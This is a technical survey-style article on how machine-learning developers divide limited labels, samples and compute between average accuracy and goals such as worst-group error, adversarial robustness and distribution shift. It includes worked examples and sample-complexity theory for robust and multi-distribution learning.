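# Allocating limited labels, samples and compute between accuracy and robustness

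## The goals, the budgets and the allocation problem

Budget allocation in machine learning is the problem of dividing a limited supply of data, correct answers and computing power among the things a developer wants from one model. A machine-learning model is a program that developers fit to examples instead of writing out its rules, and they usually judge it by the share of new cases it gets right. Many uses also require the model to work for every group of users, withstand people who tamper with its inputs, keep working after conditions change, or almost never fail. All of these goals draw on the same supply, so devoting more to one usually leaves less for the others.

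In 1934 the statistician Jerzy Neyman published a rule for dividing a fixed number of survey interviews among the parts of a population. The rule assigns more interviews to parts that are large or whose answers vary a lot. Machine-learning researchers still use it.

### What reliability can mean

The simplest goal is low average error. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) defines average error as Pr[f(x) ≠ y], the probability that the model's answer f(x) differs from the correct answer y when a pair (x, y) is drawn at random from the population. An email filter that misfiles two messages in a hundred has an average error of 2%.

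Average error is the mean of the groups' error rates, weighted by each group's share of the population, so a small group can have a very high error rate without raising the average much. Worst-group error is the highest error rate of any group. Suppose a dictation program mishears 3% of words from most speakers and 20% from the one speaker in twenty who has a particular regional accent. Its average error is still below 4%, but its worst-group error is 20%.

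Robust error concerns altered inputs, such as a junk email whose sender has respelled a few words to get past the filter. For each input x, Schmidt and colleagues define a set B(x) of allowed alterations. For an image, this set might allow every pixel to change by up to a small amount ε. Robust error is the probability that at least one member of B(x) makes the model answer wrongly. It can't be lower than average error when B(x) includes the unaltered input, as it normally does. The usual remedy is adversarial training, which takes extra computation because the developer repeatedly searches for the alteration that most increases the current model's loss and trains on the altered input.

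Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on, as when a tumour detector trained on slides from a few hospitals is used in another. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of ten datasets with such shifts, treats both kinds of data as mixtures of "domains" such as hospitals, regions or cameras. The domains in use are either new or the same ones in different proportions. In one example, a model that identifies land use from satellite images is right 55.3% of the time in the Americas and 32.8% in Africa. Some developers respond to such shifts with test-time adaptation, which means updating a deployed model on the inputs it is receiving.

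The last goal is a very low failure rate, where the failure rate is the probability that a model fails on an input drawn from its intended use. Engineers call 1 failure in 100,000 "five nines" reliability. A program that drafts refund letters for a clerk to check can get one in ten wrong and still save time, but a program that pays the refunds itself needs a much lower failure rate. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction between assistants and autonomous systems, and cite the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Ordinary random tests almost never find failures that rare. Testers can instead use importance sampling, which draws more test cases where failures are likely and then reweights the results to keep the estimate unbiased.

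Improving on one of these goals does not reliably improve the others. Koh and colleagues point out that a model can handle blurred or noisy images and still do poorly on images from a new source. Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, several times each on two benchmarks. They scored consistency between runs, tolerance of rephrased instructions and faulty tools, and whether a model's stated confidence matched its results. Over that period, accuracy rose considerably, but the combined reliability score rose only a little. This suggests that reliability needs its own budget, though two benchmarks are limited evidence.

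### Three budgets and two ways to spend them

A sample is one case collected from the world, and a label is the correct answer attached to it. A project can run short of one without running short of the other. A wildlife survey with fifty cameras photographs only so many lynx, which limits samples. A clinic may hold thousands of scans but have money for a radiologist to read only five hundred of them, which limits labels. Compute is the number of computing operations, and it is limited when, for example, a small firm has rented eight processors for one week. Developers use most compute for training, but they can also use it when a finished model produces an answer, for longer reasoning or repeated attempts, which is called answer-time compute.

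Labels can be used to improve a model or to measure its performance. One label rarely serves both purposes well, because a model's score on data it was trained on overstates its performance. Measurement alone can use up a whole budget. *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (2026) considers an analyst who has a finished model and a large unlabelled dataset but can afford to label only a fraction of the data. The method gives each data point its own probability of being labelled and produces a confidence interval rather than a better model.

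A 95% confidence interval is a range computed from a sample by a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated samples. If a model gets 12 of 100 test cases wrong, the interval for its error rate runs from roughly 6% to 18%. Halving the width takes about four times as many labels.

An allocation rule decides where each unit of the budget goes. A fixed rule sets the division in advance, while an adaptive rule adjusts it as results come in. Haghtalab, Montasser and Qiao (2025), in *Sample-Adaptivity Tradeoff in On-Demand Sampling*, formalise adaptive collection as a series of rounds. In each round, the learner draws a batch of samples from several populations and uses the results to choose how many to draw from each in the next batch. Because the rounds have to happen one after another, the work cannot all run in parallel.

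### Two groups and 1,000 labels

Suppose group A makes up 90% of a product's users and group B makes up 10%. With n labels from a group, the model's error on that group is 1/√n for group A and 2/√n for group B, so the error on group B is twice as high for the same number of labels. The developer has a budget of 1,000 labels across both groups.

Write a and b for the labels that go to A and B. The average error is

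0.9 × 1/√a + 0.1 × 2/√b = 0.9/√a + 0.2/√b.

To minimize the average error, the developer moves labels to the group where one more label lowers it most, until the two gains are equal. The gain from an extra label is 0.9/(2a^1.5) in group A and 0.2/(2b^1.5) in group B. These are equal when a/b = (0.9/0.2)^(2/3), or about 2.73, which gives 732 labels to A and 268 to B. The average error is then 4.5%, and the worst-group error, in group B, is 12.2%.

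*Representation Matters* (Rolf, Worledge and colleagues, 2021) derives the general formula. If a group has population share γ and its error with n labels falls as σ²/n^p, its best share of the labels is proportional to (γσ²)^(1/(p+1)). Here p is 1/2, and σ² is 1 for group A and 2 for group B.

Minimizing average error alone gives group B 27% of the labels, although it has only 10% of the users. Dividing the labels in proportion to the population, 900 to 100, would be worse for group B and worse on average, because error falls quickly over the first few hundred labels in a small group but very little with the nine-hundredth label in a big one.

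A developer who instead wants the lowest worst-group error has to make the two errors equal, because as long as they differ, moving a label to the group with the higher error lowers that error. Setting 1/√a = 2/√b gives b = 4a, so A gets 200 labels, B gets 800, and both errors are 7.1%.

| Labels for A | Labels for B | Error in A | Error in B | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 100 | 3.3% | 20.0% | 5.0% |
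| 732 | 268 | 3.7% | 12.2% | 4.5% |
| 500 | 500 | 4.5% | 8.9% | 4.9% |
| 200 | 800 | 7.1% | 7.1% | 7.1% |
| 549 | 800 | 4.3% | 7.1% | 4.5% |

The last row gives the number of labels needed to keep the 4.5% average error and also hold group B to 7.1%. Group B needs its 800 labels for that, and its errors then contribute 0.71 percentage points to the average. That leaves 3.84 points for group A, so group A's own error can be at most 4.27%, which takes 549 labels. The total is 1,349 labels, 35% more than the original budget of 1,000.

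### The price of reliability

The price of reliability is the average accuracy lost at a fixed budget, or the extra budget needed to keep average accuracy fixed, when the reliability goal becomes stricter. In the example, the stricter goal raises average error from 4.55% to 7.07% at a fixed budget, a loss of 2.5 percentage points of accuracy. Keeping average accuracy fixed would instead take 349 more labels.

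Anyone comparing published figures should check whether they measure extra mistakes or extra labels. The same protection for group B can be reported as 55% more mistakes on average or as 35% more labels, and its advocates will favor the smaller figure. The increase in average error also depends on how far the developer goes in protecting group B. An even split of 500 and 500 lowers group B's error from 12.2% to 8.9%, nearly two thirds of the possible improvement, and raises average error by only about 0.4 points. Getting the rest of the improvement adds more than 2 points.

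Both forms have precedents in operations research and statistics. In *The Price of Robustness*, Bertsimas and Sim (2001) studied planning problems with uncertain data, where a planner accepts a somewhat worse solution for the expected figures so that the plan still works if the figures change. They wanted the planner to be able to choose how cautious to be, much as the developer here could choose the even split. *The Price of Fairness* defines its price as the relative loss of efficiency when a central planner divides resources fairly instead of maximising the total benefit. One of the two kinds of fairness it examines, max-min fairness, puts the worst-off party first, as the 200/800 split does. In *Fairness-Aware Design for Contextual Experiments*, Gan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use the extra-budget form. They study experiments that look for the best treatment in each subgroup and guarantee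 every treatment a minimum share of trials. Their price of fairness is the number of additional samples this guarantee requires.

*Counting Under Disagreement* (2026) gives a real example of the tradeoff between accuracy and robustness under a fixed budget. The project estimates dollar totals from administrative texts and obtains reference labels for a limited number of them. With 100 labeled texts, the split that was best for the overall total gave a typical error of 5.6% on the total and 10.9% on the worst single year, while a split chosen to protect the worst-served question gave 6.0% and 9.9%. With 200 labeled texts, the same protection raised the total's error from 3.1% to 3.5% and did not improve the worst year (5.9% before, 6.0% after). Much of each year's money was in the same large texts that dominated the total, so labels chosen for the total already helped the yearly estimates.

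### When nobody knows the error curves

The worked example assumes that group A's labels do nothing for group B and that enough labels would drive either group's error to zero. Rolf and colleagues use a fuller error curve, σ²/n_g^p + τ²/n^q + δ, where n_g counts the labels from the group itself and n counts all labels. The middle term allows one group's data to help another. The constant δ is the error that remains however many labels are added. If δ were 8% for group B, no split could bring that group's error down to 7.1%.

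When one model has to serve both groups, the best split also depends on what the planner already knows. In *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025) analyse a single linear model that minimises λ times one group's error plus (1 − λ) times the other's. If the first group makes up 90% of the population, λ = 0.9 weights every person equally and λ = 0.5 weights the two groups equally. If the planner knows how the input features are distributed in each group, a version of Neyman's rule applies, and the planner should collect more samples from groups that carry more weight in the goal and whose features vary more. If the planner has to estimate those distributions as well, and the groups differ strongly in how features relate to outcomes, the best split moves towards equal numbers whatever λ is. They also stress that a group's share of the samples and its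 weight in the goal are separate choices, so group B can supply most of the labels without its errors counting for more.

The largest assumption is that the developer knows the curves. Suppose she wrongly believes that both groups follow 1/√n. To minimize the average error, she would choose 812 and 188 labels. The average would rise only slightly, to 4.6%, but group B's error would be 14.6% instead of 12.2%. To minimize the worst-group error, she would split the labels evenly, and group B's error would be 8.9% instead of 7.1%.

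She could find out by using part of the budget. After a first round of 100 labels for each group, the true errors are 10% and 20%, which reveals the factor of two. She can then send 100 of the remaining 800 labels to A and 700 to B, reaching the ideal split of 200 and 800. This is the argument for adaptive rules. But she can only estimate those errors with test labels, which come out of the same 1,000. Setting aside 100 labels for testing, 50 per group, raises the best achievable average error from 4.5% to 4.8% and still leaves her with very wide confidence intervals.

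*Prediction-Powered Conditional Inference* (2026) handles a similar difficulty in two stages. It uses a small part of the budget to estimate how variable each source of data is, then puts those estimates into the formula for the best split to allocate the rest. The small first stage is the weak point, because the recommended split can depend heavily on which pilot sample is drawn. When Rolf and colleagues fitted error curves to ten different pilot samples from one dataset, the recommended share for one group in a much larger follow-up ranged from almost nothing to 82%.

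Sample complexity turns the error curve around and asks how many samples a learner needs to reach a stated error with a stated confidence. In the example, an error of 5% takes 400 labels in group A and 1,600 in group B, and halving the error would quadruple both numbers. The confidence matters because a learner can be unlucky in its draw. Haghtalab and colleagues therefore ask that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the model's worst error over all the populations come within ε of the best that any model in the permitted class could achieve. (Their δ is a probability of bad luck, unrelated to the floor in the error curve.)

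Researchers have studied these trade-offs with several kinds of evidence. A theorem can cover every possible learning method, but only for data that meet its assumptions. Controlled experiments show what a given split did on particular datasets, and tests of measurement methods show how often an interval contained a known true value. Replaying a recorded stream of data lets researchers compare label-buying rules on the same history. Fitted scaling laws extend a trend to larger budgets, but become less reliable the further they extend it. Records of deployed systems come closest to real use. But Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) warn in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that calculating a failure rate requires a record of exposure, such as miles driven, as well as a count of failures, and that the evidence expires when the model or its tools change.

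## Theory: how many more samples resistance to altered inputs requires

A developer who wants a model to withstand altered inputs has to decide how many of the available samples to set aside for that purpose. Theorists have proved that this can require no extra samples or a number that grows with the size of the input, and that in some settings no number is enough. These results are compatible because they rest on different assumptions about the data, the predictors a learner may choose, and the correct answer for an altered input.

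### The Gaussian model

Schmidt and colleagues studied a simple classification problem. Each input is a list of d numbers and belongs to one of two classes, y = +1 or y = −1. The positive class is centred at an unknown point θ, and the negative class at −θ. An input x equals yθ plus independent Gaussian (bell-curve) noise of standard deviation σ in every number. The length of θ is √d, so its entries are typically about 1 in size. σ is a constant times d^(1/4), so the noise is larger. An adversary may then change every number in the input by up to ε.

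Without the adversary, one sample is enough for an error below 1%. The learner uses its single example (x, y) to compute w = yx, which equals θ plus noise. It then classifies a new input x′ by the sign of w·x′, the sum of the products of matching entries. The θ parts of w and x′ contribute d to the size of that sum. The main source of error is the product of the two noise terms. Its d entries have random signs and mostly cancel when added, leaving about σ²√d. Since σ² is a constant times √d, this remainder is a constant times d, and if the constant is small enough, the sign of w·x′ is almost always correct.

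The adversary prevents the cancellation by lowering the entries of x′ where w is positive and raising them where w is negative, so every change pushes the score the wrong way. The total shift in the score is ε times the sum of the absolute values of w's entries. With one sample, those entries are mostly noise of size σ, so the shift is about εσd, which exceeds d once ε is larger than about 1/σ. Averaging n samples reduces the noise in w to σ/√n and the shift to about εσd/√n. Bringing the shift below d requires at least about ε²σ² samples, which is of order ε²√d.

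For a worked case, take d = 3,072, the number of values in a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels. Let every entry of θ be 1 or −1, with σ = 4.5 and ε = 1/4. A direct calculation gives these typical errors:

| Samples | Ordinary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.01% | 11% |
| 3 | below 0.01% | 2.5% |
| 4 | below 0.01% | 0.6% |

No learning method can do much better than averaging. To prove this, Schmidt and colleagues draw the entries of θ from a standard Gaussian. After n samples, the learner's best estimate of θ is a shrunken average of the samples, μ, whose entries are typically about √(n/(σ² + n)) in magnitude. Given these samples, new positive inputs follow a distribution centred at μ, and new negative inputs follow one of the same shape centred at −μ. If no entry of μ is larger than ε in magnitude, the adversary can subtract μ from every positive input and add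 it to every negative one. The two distributions are then identical, so every classifier is wrong half the time.

The largest of d Gaussian entries is about √(2 log d) times the typical size, so this attack works until n reaches roughly ε²σ²/(2 log d). This is of order ε²√d/log d, which differs from the sufficient number of samples only by a factor of log d. The adversary needs to know the samples but not the classifier, so the same alteration defeats every learning method. The argument also applies to distribution shift, because moving the centres of the two classes by the same amounts does the same damage.

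For d = 3,072, √d is about 55. An image twice as wide and twice as tall has 12,288 values and a √d of about 111, so the required number of samples eventually doubles with each such enlargement. But the main theorems leave their constants unspecified, so 55 is not the factor by which a developer should multiply a dataset. In the table above, the factor is four. An appendix gives one explicit version, in which 64ε²√d samples suffice if σ is at most d^(1/4)/32. With d = 3,072 and ε = 1/4, that is about 222 samples, while the lower bound at this size does not rule out that a single sample is enough. The theory describes how the required number of samples grows with d, but gives little indication of what that number is for any particular kind of image.

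### Binary data and the 2018 image experiments

The same paper has a second model in which the gap disappears. Each entry of an input is +1 or −1 and matches the pattern of its class with probability 1/2 + τ, where τ is of order d^(−1/4). One sample again gives 1% ordinary error. A linear classifier, which decides by the sign of a weighted sum, still needs on the order of √d/log d samples to withstand alterations about as large as τ. It cannot withstand alterations above 3τ no matter how many samples it has.

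Adding a thresholding step to the classifier solves the problem. Before classifying, it replaces every positive entry with +1 and every negative entry with −1. An alteration smaller than 1 cannot change the sign of an entry, so this restores the original input exactly. One sample is then enough for 1% robust error at any ε below 1. Two problems that are equally easy for ordinary learning can therefore differ by a factor of about √d in how many samples they need for robustness, and the difference depends on the permitted model as well as the data.

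Schmidt and colleagues found the same pattern in real images. The handwritten digits in the MNIST dataset are almost pure black and white, and adding a thresholding layer to a neural network reduced the number of samples it needed for robustness. The layer made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. On a third dataset, with more than 600,000 photographs of house numbers, ordinary accuracy levelled off with far fewer samples than robust accuracy.

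Their best-known result is also from CIFAR-10. An adversarially trained network resisted attacks on nearly all its training images, but on new images it reached about 87% ordinary accuracy and only 47% robust accuracy. That was the best published robust accuracy for the dataset in 2018, before researchers fitted laws relating robustness to training compute. The gap in robust accuracy between training and new images suggested that the network lacked data rather than capacity, and some of the missing data can be unlabelled.

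Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues (2023), in *It Is All About Data*, reviewed 77 papers on how training data affect robustness. They concluded that robust models need more samples than merely accurate ones, especially when inputs have many features. They also found that most formal results assume simple artificial distributions like the two above, and that most experiments use only images.

### Guarantees that hold for every distribution

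Another branch of theory limits the set of predictors instead of making assumptions about the distribution of the data. It measures the richness of that set by its Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that the set can label in every possible way. Rules of the form "positive above t" on a line have VC dimension 1, because no such rule can label the lower of two points positive and the higher one negative. Straight lines that divide a plane have VC dimension 3.

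A class of predictors is learnable in the ordinary sense, whatever the distribution, exactly when its VC dimension v is finite. If some predictor in the class makes no errors, the learner needs on the order of (v + log(1/δ))/α samples to reach error α with probability 1 − δ. If every predictor makes some errors, it needs on the order of (v + log(1/δ))/α² samples to come within α of the best predictor's error with the same probability. In either case, the learner can choose the predictor in the class that fits the samples best.

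That simple method can fail when an adversary alters the inputs. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, constructed a class of VC dimension 1 on which every "proper" learner (one that must output a member of the class) fails. In a version with 300 inputs, the correct answer is +1 for all of them, and no two share an alteration. The class contains one predictor for every possible choice of 100 "weak" inputs. Each predictor answers +1 everywhere except at one alteration of each of its weak inputs, and no two predictors err at the same point.

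Suppose the data come from only 200 of the 300 inputs. The predictor whose weak inputs are the 100 that never occur is then perfectly robust. A learner that has seen 100 of the 200 inputs must still accept 100 weak inputs among the 200 it has not seen, half of which never occur. On average, 50 of the weak inputs it picks do occur, so its robust error is 25%, although its ordinary error is zero. More samples would help here, but for any number of samples there is a larger version of the problem in which that number is not enough.

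An "improper" learner, which may output a predictor from outside the class, can take a majority vote of any three predictors in the class. At most one of them fails at any given point, so the vote is right everywhere. Montasser and colleagues proved that a finite VC dimension v is enough for robust learning if the learner may be improper, but their bound on the number of samples could grow exponentially with v.

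Two papers in 2026 showed that this exponential growth is unnecessary. *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (Montasser, 2026) proved that the number of samples need only grow in proportion to v. A month later, *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (Hanneke and Shaeiri, 2026) independently proved that robust learning needs at most a constant factor more samples than ordinary learning, including when no predictor in the class is perfect. This second result holds for every set of allowed alterations, as long as the learner knows the set.

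Hanneke and Shaeiri's method takes a vote among many predictors. Each predictor trains on a random subset that keeps every example with probability 1/2, and has the lowest possible robust error on that subset, which is an idealised form of adversarial training. The proof, for the case where some predictor in the class is perfectly robust, leaves out one example at a time. Suppose the predictors trained without an example vote wrongly on some altered version of it. Then at least half of them are wrong on that version, while every predictor trained with the example is right. The examples a subset omitted can therefore be identified from its predictor's errors. A class of VC dimension v can produce only a limited number of error patterns, so a counting argument shows that the vote can go wrong in this way for at most 60v examples, however large the dataset. With v = 10 and 60,000 examples, that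 is 1%.

This result is compatible with the Gaussian one because the two compare robust learning with different baselines. Linear classifiers on d numbers have a VC dimension of about d. For 3,072 numbers and 1% error, the worst-case requirement is on the order of 300,000 samples, with or without an adversary. The Gaussian problem is much easier than the worst case, and ordinary learning needs only one sample there. A developer who has collected enough data for the hardest distribution therefore also has enough for robustness, up to a constant factor, but one who stopped as soon as ordinary accuracy was good still needs more.

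The vote also uses more compute. Montasser showed that it is enough for the number of training runs to be on the order of the "dual" VC dimension, a related measure that can be as high as 2^(v+1) − 1. He also proved that for some classes no method built on such runs can succeed with fewer, however many samples it has. For v = 10 that means 2,047 runs, whereas three are enough in ordinary learning. For linear classifiers the two dimensions are about equal, so fewer runs are needed, and they can take place in parallel. Hanneke and Shaeiri leave open whether a vote among adversarially trained neural networks works well in practice.

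All these results assume that an altered input keeps its original label. This is reasonable for junk email, which is still junk after respelling, but changing a few pixels can turn a handwritten 3 into an 8. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (Gourdeau, 2023) instead requires the model to match the true rule at the altered input. Under this definition, no non-trivial class of rules is robustly learnable for every distribution, even if the adversary can change only one bit. This is because two rules can match on every input that occurs but differ on inputs one bit away, so no number of samples can show which rule is true. Even when all inputs are equally likely, learning rules that require several yes-or-no features to be present at once takes a number of samples that grows at least as fast as 2^ρ, where ρ is the number of bits the adversary can change.

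### Withstanding nearly all alterations

A developer may need fewer samples if the model only has to resist most alterations of an input. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) counts a model as failing on an input only if it answers wrongly on more than a fraction ρ of the allowed alterations. It proves that for some classes this goal takes only a constant number of samples, the same as ordinary learning, while resistance to every alteration takes on the order of log₂(1/ρ). The difference is modest unless ρ is tiny, since log₂(1/ρ) is about 10 when ρ is 0.001. The proof also needs a different class for each value of ρ, so it shows that the saving can occur, not that it is typical.

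They also favored the weaker goal because full robustness can take arbitrarily many samples. The 2026 theorems show that, for classes with finite VC dimension, this is true only if the learner has to be proper. Proper learners can fail at the weaker goal too. Raman, Subedi and Tewari (2022), in *On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness*, found classes of VC dimension at most 1 that no proper learner can learn for a given ρ. These failures come from the sharp cutoff at ρ. If the penalty rises gradually with the share of alterations that cause errors, a proper learner succeeds with close to the ordinary number of samples.

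The gain in accuracy is easier to defend. For two Gaussian classes in d dimensions and alterations of limited length, Robey and colleagues showed that the accuracy lost to the weaker goal shrinks like 1/√d for any fixed ρ above zero, while the loss from full robustness does not shrink. This happens because, in many dimensions, a random alteration points almost entirely in directions that do not affect the answer, and only a deliberate one points straight at the boundary between the classes.

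Their experiments on CIFAR-10 show what the developer gives up. The middle column below shows the share of test images that the model classified correctly under at least 99% of random alterations.

| Training method | Ordinary accuracy | Correct on 99% of random alterations | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.4% | 79.2% | 1.3% |
| Adversarial | 84.4% | 82.3% | 47.1% |
| Probabilistically robust | 93.8% | 88.6% | 0.7% |

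The new method lost almost no ordinary accuracy and did best against random alterations, but an attacker could defeat it on more than 99% of images. It is therefore far better suited to a camera with a noisy sensor, where the alterations are random, than to a junk-mail filter, where senders alter messages deliberately to get past it.

### Large pretrained models

None of these theorems gives a useful sample count for a large model that is pretrained on a huge general dataset and then adapted to a task. The VC dimension of a network with billions of weights is so large that the worst-case bounds exceed any realistic number of labels for a single task. The bounds also assume that training finds the predictor with the lowest robust error on the samples, which adversarial training only approximates. Finally, they assume that the learner knows every allowed alteration, but nobody can list all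 the ways a user might rephrase a harmful request to a chatbot.

The theorems also assume that the learner's only information comes from the task's own samples. Schmidt and colleagues noted that a method with prior information about θ could avoid their lower bound, and pretraining can supply such information. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) compares ways of adapting pretrained models to be robust in experiments on image classifiers. It reports that models whose pretraining was already adversarial clearly performed best when resources for adaptation were limited.

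*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) analyses simplified versions of the networks behind language models. The networks train on many two-class Gaussian problems, then classify data from a new one using a few labelled examples in the input, without further training. Adversarial pretraining makes them optimally robust on the new problem, but ordinary pretraining does not, even with unlimited pretraining problems and unlimited examples in the input.

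If this result carries over to real models, a developer could do adversarial training once and reuse the model for many later tasks, instead of collecting extra samples for each. However, the proof covers only linear networks and Gaussian data, and it does not show how many labels a robust commercial model would save on a real task.

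## Theory: what adaptive sampling saves when one model must serve several populations

In the example with groups A and B, labels from one group did not help with the other. In practice, a single model trained on both can use labels from one group to improve on the other, because many patterns hold in both. Theorists have calculated how many samples this sharing saves when the goal is a low worst-group error. The possible saving is large, but a learner gets most of it only by choosing which group to sample next as results come in.

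### One predictor for k populations

In multi-distribution learning, the task described earlier, a learner draws labelled samples from k populations and must find one predictor whose largest error across them is within ε of the best possible in a given class. *Collaborative PAC Learning* (Blum, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2017) introduced the problem for k players, such as hospitals, who want to learn the same rule from different data.

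The cost depends on k and on d, which from here on is the VC dimension of the class, not the number of values in an input. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the required numbers of samples are:

| Situation | Fixed, even allocation | Adaptive allocation |
|---|---|---|
| Some predictor is perfect on every population | dk/ε | (d + k)/ε |
| No predictor is perfect | dk/ε² | (d + k)/ε² |

With d = 1,000, k = 100 and ε = 5%, the fixed allocation needs 2 million samples if a perfect predictor exists and 40 million if none does. The adaptive allocation needs 22,000 and 440,000, respectively. Learning a single population would take 20,000 or 400,000, so the adaptive learner needs only 10% more samples to cover all 100.

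The even allocation needs many samples because it amounts to sampling from the average of all the populations. A predictor that is wrong on 5% of one population and perfect on the other 99 has an average error of only 0.05%. To be sure that no population has an error above ε, the learner has to reduce the average error to ε/k, which takes dk/ε samples.

The saving is a factor of dk/(d + k), or 91 in this example. This factor is always below the smaller of d and k, so for a very simple class with d = 5, the saving is less than a factor of five however many populations there are. The omitted logarithms reduce the saving further. Known adaptive methods for the first row need at least an extra factor of log k, about 5 for 100 populations.

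### How reweighting produces the saving

*Is Multi-Distribution Learning as Easy as PAC Learning* (Hanashiro, Shetty and Jaillet, 2026) describes a simple version of Blum and colleagues' method. The learner samples evenly from all the populations and picks the predictor with the fewest errors. If its average error is ε/2, at most half of the populations can have an error above ε, because otherwise the average would be higher. The learner tests the predictor on a few samples from each population, sets aside the populations that pass, and repeats the process with the rest. This deals with 100 populations in at most seven rounds. In the number of samples needed, d and k add instead of multiplying because the learner trains only once per round, on pooled data, and treats the populations separately only in the short tests.

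The result is up to seven predictors, each good for different populations, which helps only if the developer knows which population a new case comes from. To get a single predictor, the learner can play a game against an imaginary opponent who assigns a weight to each population, starting with equal weights. In each round, the learner samples from the weighted mixture and picks the best predictor for it, and the opponent then raises the weights of the populations on which that predictor did badly. Suppose there are 100 populations and the opponent doubles a population's weight each time the predictor does badly on it. If this happens three times to one population and never to the other 99, that population's share of the samples rises from 1% to 7.5%. After the last round, the learner combines the predictors from all the rounds into one.

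The learner does well in every round on the mixture that the opponent chose, so the opponent does badly overall. The reweighting rule guarantees that the opponent still does nearly as well as it would have by putting all the weight on any one population from the start. The combined predictor must therefore do well on every population. *Tight Bounds for Collaborative PAC Learning via Multiplicative Weights* (Chen, Zhang and Zhou, 2018) used this approach to reduce the sample overhead of serving k populations with one predictor from a factor of order (ln k)² to one of order ln k. For 100 populations, (ln k)² is about 21 and ln k is about 5.

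The game takes more rounds when no predictor is perfect: about (ln k)/ε², or roughly 1,800 in the running example. If every round used (d + k)/ε² new samples, the total would far exceed the fixed allocation's 40 million. *The Sample Complexity of Multi-Distribution Learning for VC Classes* (Awasthi, Haghtalab and Zhao, 2023) therefore posed as an open problem whether (d + k)/ε² samples are enough in total.

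Two groups solved it independently. Peng (2023), in *The sample complexity of multi-distribution learning*, came very close to this figure with a method that takes exponential time. Zhang, Zhan and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Multi-Distribution Learning*, matched it up to logarithmic factors with a practical procedure that reuses old samples. Their learner collects more data from a population only when that population's weight exceeds its previous maximum, so the total number of samples depends on the sum of the populations' maximum weights.

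They proved that this sum is at most of order log⁸(k/(εδ)), where δ is the allowed probability of failure. With 100 populations and ε = δ = 5%, log⁸(k/(εδ)) is more than 100 million, although the sum of 100 weights can never exceed 100. The theorem therefore shows that the saving appears as k becomes very large, but it guarantees no saving for 100 populations unless its unstated constant is tiny.

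### How many rounds are enough

If a clinic needs a month to recruit and diagnose a batch of patients, seven rounds take seven months and 1,800 are impossible.

Haghtalab and colleagues proved that when a perfect predictor exists, the minimum number of samples needed with r rounds is about d·k^(Θ(1/r))/ε, where Θ(1/r) means some constant times 1/r. Their algorithm uses about (k^(2/r)·d + k)/ε samples, and they show that a factor of about k^(1/r) is unavoidable. In the running example, one round takes 2 million samples. Four rounds take about 200,000, and a more elaborate version of the algorithm achieves the same in three. About log k rounds bring the total within logarithmic factors of the minimum of 22,000. The first few rounds therefore save the most samples. With two rounds, the general algorithm saves nothing, but the lower bound doesn't rule out a saving of about tenfold.

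The exponent 2/r comes from the final vote among the r predictors. With fewer rounds, each predictor has to be accurate on more of the populations. For the vote to succeed on every population, each round's predictor can fail on populations holding at most about 1/(4k^(2/r)) of the current weight, which is 2.5% for k = 100 populations and r = 4 rounds. To guarantee this in that example, the learner must make its error on the mixture about 40 times smaller than the error it accepts on any one population, which takes about 40 times as many samples.

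To show the value of a third round, they use an example with populations of very different difficulty. Suppose 89 of the 100 populations take 10 samples each to learn, ten take 100 each, and one takes 1,000. The learner doesn't know which is which, and samples from one population give no information about another. It can't tell a population that needs 100 samples from one that needs 1,000 until it has drawn about 100 from that population.

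With three rounds, the learner first draws 10 samples from every population, which is enough for the 89 easy ones. It then draws 100 from each of the remaining 11, which is enough for ten of them, and finally draws 1,000 from the last. With only two rounds, it has to skip one of the smaller draws, so some populations get more samples than they need.

| Plan | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Total |
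|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three rounds | 100 × 10 | 11 × 100 | 1 × 1,000 | 3,100 |
| Two rounds, skipping the middle step | 100 × 10 | 11 × 1,000 | – | 12,000 |
| Two rounds, skipping the first step | 100 × 100 | 1 × 1,000 | – | 11,000 |
| One round | 100 × 1,000 | – | – | 100,000 |

Haghtalab and colleagues prove that no two-round method can do much better than these two. Adaptive sampling helps only because the developer doesn't know in advance which populations are harder. A developer who knew how many samples each of the 100 populations needs could finish in one round with 2,890, and if all the populations were known to be equally hard, an even split would be fine.

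When no predictor is perfect, they reduce the number of rounds to about √k, again up to logarithmic factors, without increasing the number of samples. Their method follows the game of Zhang and colleagues but collects data in larger batches. Each batch is large enough to let the weights grow for a while, and the game continues on stored data until a weight exceeds the level that data can support. Since a weight can only rise from 1/k to 1, this happens a limited number of times. For 100 populations √k is 10, and unlike the earlier figure of 1,800, it grows only logarithmically as ε shrinks.

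Nobody has proved whether the number of rounds can fall to a power of log(k/ε) while the number of samples stays near (d + k)/ε². Haghtalab and colleagues show that this is impossible for methods that only fit predictors to weighted mixtures and measure their errors, at least when ε is below about 1/k. Such methods may have to discover the important populations one after another, because each can be detected only when the earlier ones have enough weight. A method that uses the samples differently might avoid this, and Haghtalab and colleagues name Peng's as a candidate.

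### The cost of checking when labels are noisy

Real labels usually contain some mistakes, which puts most projects between the two rows of the first table. Hanashiro and colleagues studied the case where the best predictor is the same for every population but a limited fraction of labels is wrong. For a single population, noise of this kind barely matters, and the cost remains about d/ε. They had hoped that k populations would cost about (d + k)/ε, and proved that the cost is instead at least of order

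d/ε + k × min(1/ε², d/ε).

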